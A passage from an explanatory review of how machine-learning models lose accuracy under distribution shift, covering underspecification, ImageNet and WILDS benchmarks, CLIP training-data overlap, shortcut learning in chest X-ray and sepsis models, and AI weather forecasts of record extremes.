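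Their experiment with year labels fits this prediction. Each prompt began with a year from 2024 to 2027. The fine-tuning examples came from three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. The 2024 policy supplied 80% of the examples, the 2025 policy 15% and the 2026 policy 5%. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions gave the last two policies the same reward, since both answer them. The 2025 policy had three times as many fine-tuning examples as the 2026 policy, and after training the model used it 81% of the time. Further training on 2026 questions raised the model's use of the 2026 policy to 96%. Each round corrected the model's behaviour on the year it trained on, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

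The zero for 2027 was partly a result of the setup, since none of the three policies answered 2027 questions. The first experiment also had no policy that answered under both labels. Such a policy would have earned as much reward as Alice in training, and training could have selected it if it had a large enough head start. The experiments therefore show that reinforcement learning may select among behaviours a model already has without creating a more general one, but they do not estimate how often ordinary models contain such mixtures. Barzdukas and colleagues describe the setup as deliberately simple and artificial, and offer it as proof that such failures are possible.

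### What a held-out test can and cannot reveal

A held-out test from the training context predicts average performance on more cases of the same kind. For example, every copy of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained scored about 84% on held-out MultiNLI examples, and would have scored about the same on more of them.

A test set from the training context cannot separate rules that behave alike there. A larger test set would measure each copy's risk in that context more precisely, but the ranking on MultiNLI would still barely help predict the ranking on HANS. Held-out scores can still distinguish good models from poor ones, as Vedantam and colleagues found with their image classifiers, though they help much less when the candidates' scores are nearly equal.

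Even within the training context, picking the seed with the best score may achieve little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller BERT on another language task. The 15% of runs that did best on one held-out set beat the average on a second by only 0.09%. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that researchers in medical imaging need stronger evidence before they call one model better than another, because two runs of the same model may also differ.

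Retraining a model with new seeds and comparing the copies on stress tests reveals some of what a held-out score does not measure. If the copies disagree, the training data did not determine their behaviour. Agreement is less informative, since the CoinRun agents agreed with one another but still missed the coin. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing only the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally good rules, so their method underestimates the problem.

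Averaging the copies' predictions does not reliably fix the problem either. On pixelated images, the average of all 50 standard networks did worse than the best single network. Identifying that network requires testing on pixelated images, and doing well on them is a poor guide to performance under other changes, because scores on different stress tests were often only weakly related. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend designing stress tests around each application's requirements instead of relying on a standard set.

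## How much accuracy is lost on new data, and what broader training data changes

To find out what a change of context costs, researchers train a model in one set of contexts and test it in another, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. The simplest measure is the shift term from earlier, the rise in the model's error between the old context and the new one. But the new context may just contain harder cases, on which any model would do worse. Telling the two effects apart takes a second model. Let h_P be the model trained in the old context and h_Q a model trained on equally many examples from the new one. Then

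R_Q(h_P) − R_P(h_P) = [ R_Q(h_P) − R_Q(h_Q) ] + [ R_Q(h_Q) − R_P(h_P) ]

The first bracket is the cost of having trained in a different context, and the second is the difference in difficulty.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, gives the example of a model that learns to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and then has to find them in North American ones. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where they grow closer together. Suppose the model misses 10% of them in Europe and 30% in North America, while a model trained in North America misses 22% there. Then only 8 points of the 20-point increase come from the change of context, and the other 12 come from the North American photographs being harder.

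The second model needs as many labelled examples from the new context as the first had from the old one, and these rarely exist. Koh and colleagues could not make this comparison for any of their datasets. Where possible, they instead replaced part of the training set with examples from the new context. A model trained on such a mixture has to perform well in both contexts, so using it for comparison may understate how much accuracy is lost because of the shift.

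### Repeating ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made an early measurement of how much accuracy is lost on new data, and tried to change the context as little as possible. They built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions for selecting the images that showed each class. The new set had 10,000 images, enough to keep the sampling error within about one percentage point.

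Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. One suspect was the old test set itself, which researchers had used for years to choose between designs. If that had inflated the scores, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. In fact they gained slightly more, as the fitted line shows:

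new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

This does not rule out a form of overfitting that costs every model the same amount, but Recht and colleagues think a difference between the two sets of images is the likelier cause. At least ten workers had judged each candidate photograph, and the share who said it showed the class gives a rough idea of how clear the image is. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool, using different rules for this share:

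| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest share in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the first and the last. The ImageNet drop is therefore poor evidence of how much accuracy is lost by training in the wrong context, since much of it may reflect harder images. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) supports this reading. It scores each test image by how confusing it is to a model, and attributes a major part of the accuracy drop on several shifted datasets to a larger share of confusing images. "Harder" here means harder for models. When Recht and colleagues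 tested people on the images hardest for models in CIFAR-10 and a similar replication of it, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the old and new images.

### New hospitals, cameras and countries

The WILDS datasets involve larger changes. The table gives four of the gaps that Koh and colleagues measured for models trained by ERM.

| Task | New context | Score in the new context | Comparison score | Source of the comparison |
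|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue (Camelyon17) | Another hospital | 70.3% | 93.2% | Same model, old hospitals |
| Animal species (iWildCam) | Other camera sites | 31.0 | 47.0 | Same model, old sites |
| Wheat heads (GlobalWheat) | Other countries | 49.6% | 63.3% | Model trained partly on the new countries |
| Land use (FMoW), worst region | Later years | 32.3% | 48.6% | Model trained partly on the later years |

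The iWildCam scores are macro F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that counts rare species as heavily as common ones. The comparison does not control for difficulty, but this is hardly necessary because Koh and colleagues divided the dataset's 323 cameras at random, so the new sites should be about as hard as the old ones on average.

Most of the 23-point gap on Camelyon17 probably comes from the shift between hospitals, which differ mainly in how they stain and photograph the tissue. The dataset has only five hospitals, and the one in the test set could be unusually difficult, but some networks in a later study scored about 95% there, so the task is feasible.

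These gaps are not typical of all changes of context, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy fell substantially. They left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including driving scenes from new locations and restaurant and shop reviews by new users.

### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line relationship found in the ImageNet replication is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy in its training context against its accuracy in a new one. On satellite images, for example, a straight line explained 98.4% of the variation among 162 models. Old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same lines as modern networks. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of data from the old context moved it along the line but not off it.

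The lines are straightest after a change of scale. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The probit of an accuracy a is Φ⁻¹(a), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why lines appear on this scale. Give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

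accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

The probit of accuracy is a linear function of skill on any such test set, so the probits on two test sets are linear functions of each other. With σ = 1, raising the mean difficulty from 0 to 0.5 lowers the accuracy of a classifier of skill 1 from 76% to 64%, and that of a classifier of skill 2 from 92% to 86%. The better classifier loses less, as in the ImageNet replication. A linear relationship between the probits can therefore arise when the new images differ from the old only in difficulty.

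The line provides a baseline for judging whether a training method helps with new contexts in particular. Let β(a) be the accuracy in the new context that the line predicts for a model with accuracy a in the old one, where the line comes from models trained only on the old context. The effective robustness of a model h is its height above that line:

ρ(h) = acc_Q(h) − β( acc_P(h) )

On the ImageNet line, a model with 75% accuracy on the old images should score about 63% on the new ones. If it scores 68%, its effective robustness is 5 points. A second model that scores 81% on the old images and 70% on the new ones is more accurate on both sets but has almost no effective robustness. More data of the same kind improves accuracy in the new context without adding effective robustness.

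Pretraining on other data sometimes makes accuracy on new data higher than accuracy on familiar data would predict. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the usual line relating the two accuracies for satellite images, but a different line for wildlife photographs. They suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles may help with new camera sites, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly overhead.

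### Where the line breaks or reverses

On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital does not rise linearly with accuracy at the training hospitals. Networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each design's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and ImageNet pretraining did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation narrowed the spread considerably.

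A theorem by Miller and colleagues gives one idea of when to expect a line. Suppose the inputs of two classes form two round clouds in a space with many dimensions. In the new context the distance between the clouds changes by a factor α, their width changes by a factor γ, and their centres also move in a random direction. For every linear rule chosen without knowledge of that direction,

Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_P)

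With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a rule with 95% accuracy falls to about 88%, and one with 80% falls to about 72%. The random movement hardly matters, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the rule uses. The theorem fails if the clouds are stretched in some directions and the new context adds equal noise in every direction. This agrees with an experiment in which Miller and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 images. A line explained 93% of the variation between models when the noise had the same shape as the data, but only 44% when it was equal in every direction.

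A reversed shortcut also violates the theorem's assumptions, because it moves the data along a direction that the rules use. In the two-hospital case, the rule that follows feature B is better in training and worse at the next hospital, so the line through the two rules slopes downwards. On popular benchmarks, however, the lines mostly slope upwards, and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully implemented ERM did as well as methods designed for new contexts. One possible conclusion is that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

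Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw the opposite conclusion. They derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A benchmark that shows the line is therefore "misspecified" for this purpose, because the shortcuts still work in its new contexts. This was true of most of the leading datasets they examined. An article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to rely on the tube. If all the hospitals in a benchmark mostly X-rayed patients after treatment, the tube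 would be a useful cue at every one of them, and a model that misses untreated patients could still score well.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the benchmark is for. If the new contexts are a fair sample of the places where people will use the model, average accuracy there is a useful forecast of its accuracy in use, even if the model relies on shortcuts. But average accuracy is a poor guide to what happens when a shortcut fails, or to how patients fare if the shortcut has already failed for them.

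Average accuracy can hide such patients even within one test set. Suppose that at the next hospital feature B agrees with the diagnosis for 95% of patients in most wards, as in training, but for only 40% in a few wards that treat a tenth of the patients. Following B gives the right diagnosis for 89.5% of patients overall and following A for 85%, so B, which also scored higher in training, still looks better. But in those few wards, B is right for only 40% of patients and A for 85%.

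Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for groups like this in real data. They trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which examples from the new context each model got right. A search procedure then selected examples on which models with higher accuracy in the old context tended to do worse. They measured the final correlation on models not used in the search, to guard against chance patterns.

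On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between models' accuracy on the old data and on the new data was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. At one Camelyon17 hospital, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or lower) held about 40% of the images. In PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons must classify sketches, the largest such subset held only 6%. Neither random subsets nor the images that models most often got wrong showed a clear reversal, so general difficulty does not explain the negative correlations.

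The search procedure is designed to find reversals, and it needs the correct answers from the new context. A hospital therefore cannot use it to identify in advance which of its patients a better-scoring model will serve worse. In the X-ray subset, some conditions of the lining of the lung were more common than in the full set, but for most datasets Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues could not reliably say what the selected images had in common.

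### Models trained on web images

Training on data from many contexts might lift a model above the line, even if more data from the old context only moves it along the line. The best-known test of this idea is CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images from the web with their captions. It can then classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes, with no further training. CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, are above the line because they do worse than ImageNet-trained networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs but better on sketches, paintings and other renditions of the same objects.

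But a collection that large contains many sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard test set of drawings, had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified about 69% of sketches correctly when LAION-400M contained a near-duplicate, and about 35% when it contained nothing similar.

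That difference could instead arise because unusual sketches are harder anyway, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the training data. They measured the similarity of two images by how close together an existing CLIP model placed them. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that picture was. The remaining LAION images therefore included no closer matches to the test images than ImageNet did. A new CLIP model trained on them was only slightly less accurate on the corresponding tests, so close matches could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

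This procedure still left many sketches and paintings in the training set because it removed only those too close to a test image. The follow-up study *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed all such renditions. It trained a classifier to separate them from natural images, then used it to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION-400M. A CLIP model trained only on the natural images did significantly worse on renditions. The study concludes that CLIP's earlier success came from "domain contamination", meaning its training data already included the supposedly new domain.

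The two results are compatible. CLIP does generalise within a style, since it can recognise a sketch unlike any it has seen if it has seen other sketches. It transfers much less well from photographs alone to a style missing from its training data. In terms of the earlier theory, web-scale training helps largely by widening P until it covers the new context, much as adding enough records from the next hospital made ERM select feature A. A larger dataset does not guarantee this coverage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that CLIP trained on a quarter of LAION-400M, chosen for its similarity to six ImageNet-based test sets, did about as well as CLIP trained on the full collection.

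Pretraining on the web also makes it harder to know what a test measures. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the standard definition of the task ignores pretrained weights, which may already carry information about the "unseen" context. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they tested vision-language models on their selected subsets without further training. The correlations were no longer negative and ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. They do not count this as robustness, because the models may have trained on all of the public datasets involved or on none of them.

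### Measurements from 2026

Recent studies find that broad pretraining greatly improves performance in new contexts but does not eliminate the loss. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) trained driving systems on recordings made on rural roads in dry summer daylight, then tested them in other conditions. The best system without pretrained vision features succeeded 57.2% of the time. With features from one of three large pretrained models, the same design succeeded 84.0% to 88.5% of the time. The pretraining data probably included snow, darkness and city streets, so the gain does not necessarily mean that these models cope with conditions that are new to them.

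Medical scans are a harder test because they are much rarer on the web than street scenes. The survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that vision-language models that score well on everyday photographs may perform much worse on medical images, charts or unusual viewpoints, and that most benchmarks would not reveal this drop.

Pretraining on scans helps somewhat. *nnFoundation* (2026) tested models that outline structures in three-dimensional scans, using seven pairs of old and new datasets. It scored the models with Dice coefficients, which measure the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline on a scale from 0 to 1.

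| Model | Old context | New context | Average share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, pretrained | 0.849 | 0.749 | 88.2% |
| Convolutional network, not pretrained | 0.824 | 0.704 | 85.4% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.822 | 0.727 | 88.5% |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.655 | 0.512 | 78.2% |

The drops may partly reflect differences in difficulty between the paired datasets, but these affect the versions with and without pretraining alike. Pretraining reduced the convolutional network's drop from 0.120 to 0.100, a small change given how much the results varied across the seven pairs. The transformer, a design that usually needs more data, gained far more from pretraining in both contexts, and its drop shrank from 0.143 to 0.095.

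## Failures in hospitals and other real settings

Researchers chose the contexts in benchmarks like WILDS for testing, whereas some hospital models already raise alarms about real patients. Most of the evidence on hospital models comes from external validation, which means testing a trained model on data from places or times not used in its development. Models often do worse on these tests, but it can be hard to tell why. Harder cases, a different definition of the disease or too few training examples can all lower performance in a way that looks like the effect of a new context.

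### Pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained image networks on chest X-rays from two US hospitals, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai in New York. They used 158,323 X-rays in all, including some from a group of Indiana hospitals that they kept for testing only. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

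| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Each model trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other hospital. Neither model did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could have missed a sizeable drop in performance.

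The score of 0.931 overstates how well the jointly trained network detects pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data but only 20% of the other images. A rule that ignored the image and ranked Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's had an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on one hospital at a time, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. It scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital network, but with so few cases there, the difference could be chance.

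Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every sample, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the samples differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
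| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the disease, the network did better on familiar data and worse on data from Indiana. The hospital corresponded to feature B in the two-hospital case.

A separate network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Hiding the token would probably not have prevented this, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

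The problem can also arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly classified every portable X-ray as coming from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, which Zech and colleagues noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could improve its score by recognising the scanner.

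The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Several groups published models for detecting the disease on chest X-rays, trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt this kind of model using 408 positive images from websites and figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from NIH.

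The model did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A model trained on the Spanish images also did well on familiar data and poorly on the other set, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region. Shortcuts evidently remained because the positives came from more hospitals than the negatives and from a different period.

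DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations for the drop. Performance dropped just as much with simpler models, which might be less prone to shortcuts. The drop also remained when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because a positive label might have meant something different in the Spanish data. Images in scientific papers tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs.

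They then edited images to see what the model was using. They swapped the markers that show left and right between a positive patient's X-ray and a negative patient's. Putting the positive patient's marker on the negative patient's X-ray multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and the reverse swap divided the odds for the positive patient by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

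The images also contained real signs of disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a network to make negative X-rays look positive, it clouded the lungs as well as changing the markers and borders. But they concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of the model's performance.

DeGrave and colleagues also identify a weakness of external validation. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back, about as well at new hospitals as at old ones. If such a feature is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a model that relies on it will pass the external test. They therefore recommend checking which features a model uses, in addition to how well it scores.

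### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose medical-records software many US hospitals use, released a model that warns staff of patients at risk. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, so a simple shortage of data is unlikely to explain its later poor performance.

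*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations in which sepsis occurred, or 67%. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, so roughly seven in eight of its alerts were false.

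Part of the gap between the two evaluations may come from different definitions of sepsis. The Michigan team used criteria from US public health agencies, while Epic's definition depended on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but says a definition based on billing codes alone is imprecise and has little clinical meaning. The fall in performance therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change in what counts as a correct answer.

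The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so this input can raise a model's score without giving anyone an earlier warning. Like the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, antibiotic orders are a shortcut that may work in every hospital but be of little use to patients.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first model's AUC in external validations at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

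Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it before use. It outperformed the original at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

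| Health system | AUC, new version | Risk score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged encounters that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

Even after local adjustment, the same score meant different things at different sites. Michigan's threshold for catching 60% of its cases was 14, so it would have caught fewer if it had copied Emory's alarm threshold of 37.

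Wong, Currey and colleagues offer several reasons for the variation. Sepsis that starts during a hospital stay is more complex and harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with, and Michigan and Oregon had more of it. The hospitals included from those two systems were also all specialist referral centres, with sicker patients. The systems also differed in how quickly staff ran a blood count. The model is unreliable in the first hour without one, so the researchers excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the analysis, compared with 10% of Emory's.

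Much of the difference between sites may come from harder patients rather than a mismatch between the model and its context. Distinguishing these causes would require a comparison model trained at each site. The study also cannot show how much of the improvement over the original version came from local adjustment, because none of the four sites used the new version without that adjustment.

Even with the better model, staff who wanted to catch sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. An AUC does not directly show the first version's missed cases or the second version's false alarms.

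Some models do transfer to new settings. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, reports that a different sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, performed strongly in an external validation across several health systems. The review describes such results as uncommon.

*Artificial Intelligence in Predictive Healthcare*, a 2025 systematic review, reports that most of the studies it covered named poor generalisation to other institutions as a major concern. The problem seems to persist after approval. In *The Home Field Algorithm*, Zach Evans describes a review by Chen, Li and Lin of 171 studies of medical models already approved or in clinical use. Evans takes the review as evidence against the assumption that developers can solve the problem of unfamiliar populations once, before a model reaches wide use.

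### A failure with two explanations

Antipsychotic drugs help some people with schizophrenia much more than others, and doctors would like to know in advance whom they will help. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tried to predict this with usable data from 1,513 patients in five international drug trials. Their models used 217 variables, such as symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict whether a patient's symptoms would be mild enough after four weeks to count as remission. The researchers scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on patients who reached remission and the accuracy on those who did not, so guessing gives 0.50.

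| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients as in training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| New patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Training on four trials, testing on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The drop from 0.72 to 0.60 is ordinary overfitting, since the patients in both tests came from the same trials. The further drop to 0.54 might come from a change of context. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the trials may have enrolled patients who were too different, that the trials may not have collected the most useful information, or that outcomes may depend on details of each trial. Researchers cannot measure the effect of a trial's recruitment rules or treatment protocol from that trial alone, because these are the same for everyone in it.

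In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that 217 variables were too many for so few patients. They obtained data from 18 placebo-controlled trials, including the five Chekroud and colleagues had used, and kept only 33 variables: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient received the drug or a placebo. They drew training and test patients at random from the pooled trials, so differences between trials could not explain a poor result.

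With the 33 variables, one type of model had a balanced accuracy of 0.58 and another 0.61. These scores fell to 0.54 and 0.53 when columns of random numbers were added to bring the total number of variables up to what Chekroud and colleagues had used. Useless variables were therefore enough to reproduce the failure without any change of context.

A combination of five models using the 33 variables did better, reaching 0.60 with 384 training patients and 0.63 with 4,384. It reached 0.68 on three further trials not used in training. When Hieronymus and colleagues held out each of the 18 trials in turn, 16 results fell within the range they would expect from random splits of the same size.

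This makes the schizophrenia study weaker evidence about contexts than it first appeared. Hieronymus and colleagues show that prediction is possible despite differences between trials, though they do not rule out that those differences contributed to the failure. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* supports their finding. It trained separate models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 people in a first episode of psychosis, then tested each on the other group. Balanced accuracy for remission was 63.5% to 65.7%, within the 62.4% to 69% range the models had reached on their own groups.

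None of these scores is high enough to guide treatment. Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge that some of the predictive skill may be trivial, because patients whose symptoms are already close to the cut-off for remission are more likely to cross it.

### Does a model have to work everywhere?

Clinical models usually go through external validation after internal testing and before any study of their effect on patients, according to Youssef, Pencina and colleagues. Many medical journals require results from an outside group of patients. Futoma and colleagues object that this requirement can lead people to discard useful models. They distinguish three levels of generality. A model may work only on the kind of data it was trained on, keep working at the same hospital in later years, or also work at other hospitals.

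Their main example is hypothetical. A large specialist hospital, A, builds a model to identify patients at high risk of catching a contagious diarrhoeal infection during their stay. A study that follows new patients finds that the model helps staff prevent outbreaks, and the hospital puts it into general use. A rural partner hospital, B, then adopts the model, but it performs poorly there. An investigation finds that hospital A has a policy controlling antibiotic use and hospital B does not. The model had learned to predict infections under that policy.

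Futoma and colleagues argue that hospital A should keep the model because its accurate predictions benefit patients there, and a failure elsewhere does not make those predictions worse. On this view, working everywhere matters only as a sign that a model will work where someone wants to use it, and a hospital can check that directly.

They also see a drawback in demanding generality. Local habits, such as when staff order a test, are often strong predictors of what will happen to a patient. A model that has to work everywhere must do without much of this information, and may be mediocre at every hospital. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* provides some supporting evidence from intensive care, where simpler models trained only on a hospital's own data often did better than complex models trained elsewhere.

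In their view, other hospitals can reuse the method. Hospital B could follow the same steps with its own records, and hospital C, a neighbouring specialist centre with similar practices, might be able to use hospital A's model unchanged.

They set limits on their argument. Every model in clinical use has to keep working over time at its own hospital, so hospital A would have to update its model if it dropped its antibiotic policy. A model meant to reveal how a disease works, for example by finding biomarkers of severe COVID-19, should not depend on local practice. Nigam Shah of Stanford adds, in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable*, that a fair model has to work for every racial and ethnic group, even if it serves only one hospital.

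The best argument for external validation is that it can expose what a model relies on, so it can be worth doing even for a model that will only be used where it was developed. Nobody knew that the predictions of hospital A's model depended on the antibiotic policy until the model failed at hospital B. Without that failure, hospital A might have changed the policy without realising that the model needed attention. The X-ray results from Mount Sinai also support testing elsewhere, since recognising the scanner would have improved a model's score on the hospital's own images.

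Futoma and colleagues can accept much of this. They want hospitals to ask whether a model is right for the right reasons, and they cite models that learned asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did die less often, but only because they received more intensive care. They also agree that data from several hospitals are the only way to confirm that a model works at a new institution. They object to treating success at other hospitals as a condition for using a model at all.

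The two positions lead to much the same practice for a model that a company sells to hundreds of hospitals. Michigan could not have predicted how well the sepsis model would work there from a good average across outside hospitals, nor could other hospitals have predicted their own results from success at one. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore advise each health system to run its own validation. This is harder for small hospitals, because a test on 500 patients leaves a margin of about six percentage points on the error rate, by the one-rule bound from earlier, and few of those patients may have the disease.

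Some tasks also vary less between hospitals than others. Futoma and colleagues suggest that broad generality might be feasible for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In a large study by Ting and colleagues, which Zech and colleagues cite, networks for detecting eye disease had AUCs between 0.889 and 0.983 at outside hospitals. Their agreement with human experts varied more, from 65.8% to 91.2%.

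### Storms outside the training record

Local validation needs past cases from the place where people will use the model, and there are none for an event more extreme than any on record. Weather forecasting is a good test case because it has a strong alternative to machine learning. A conventional forecast computes the weather from the laws of physics, which also hold in unprecedented storms, whereas a learned model relies only on patterns in past weather.

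Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested AI weather models on tropical cyclones stronger than any in their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that physics-based models forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models did. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) calls the shortcomings exposed by these evaluations substantial, and says they raised the concern that learned models succeed only in conditions their training data represent well.

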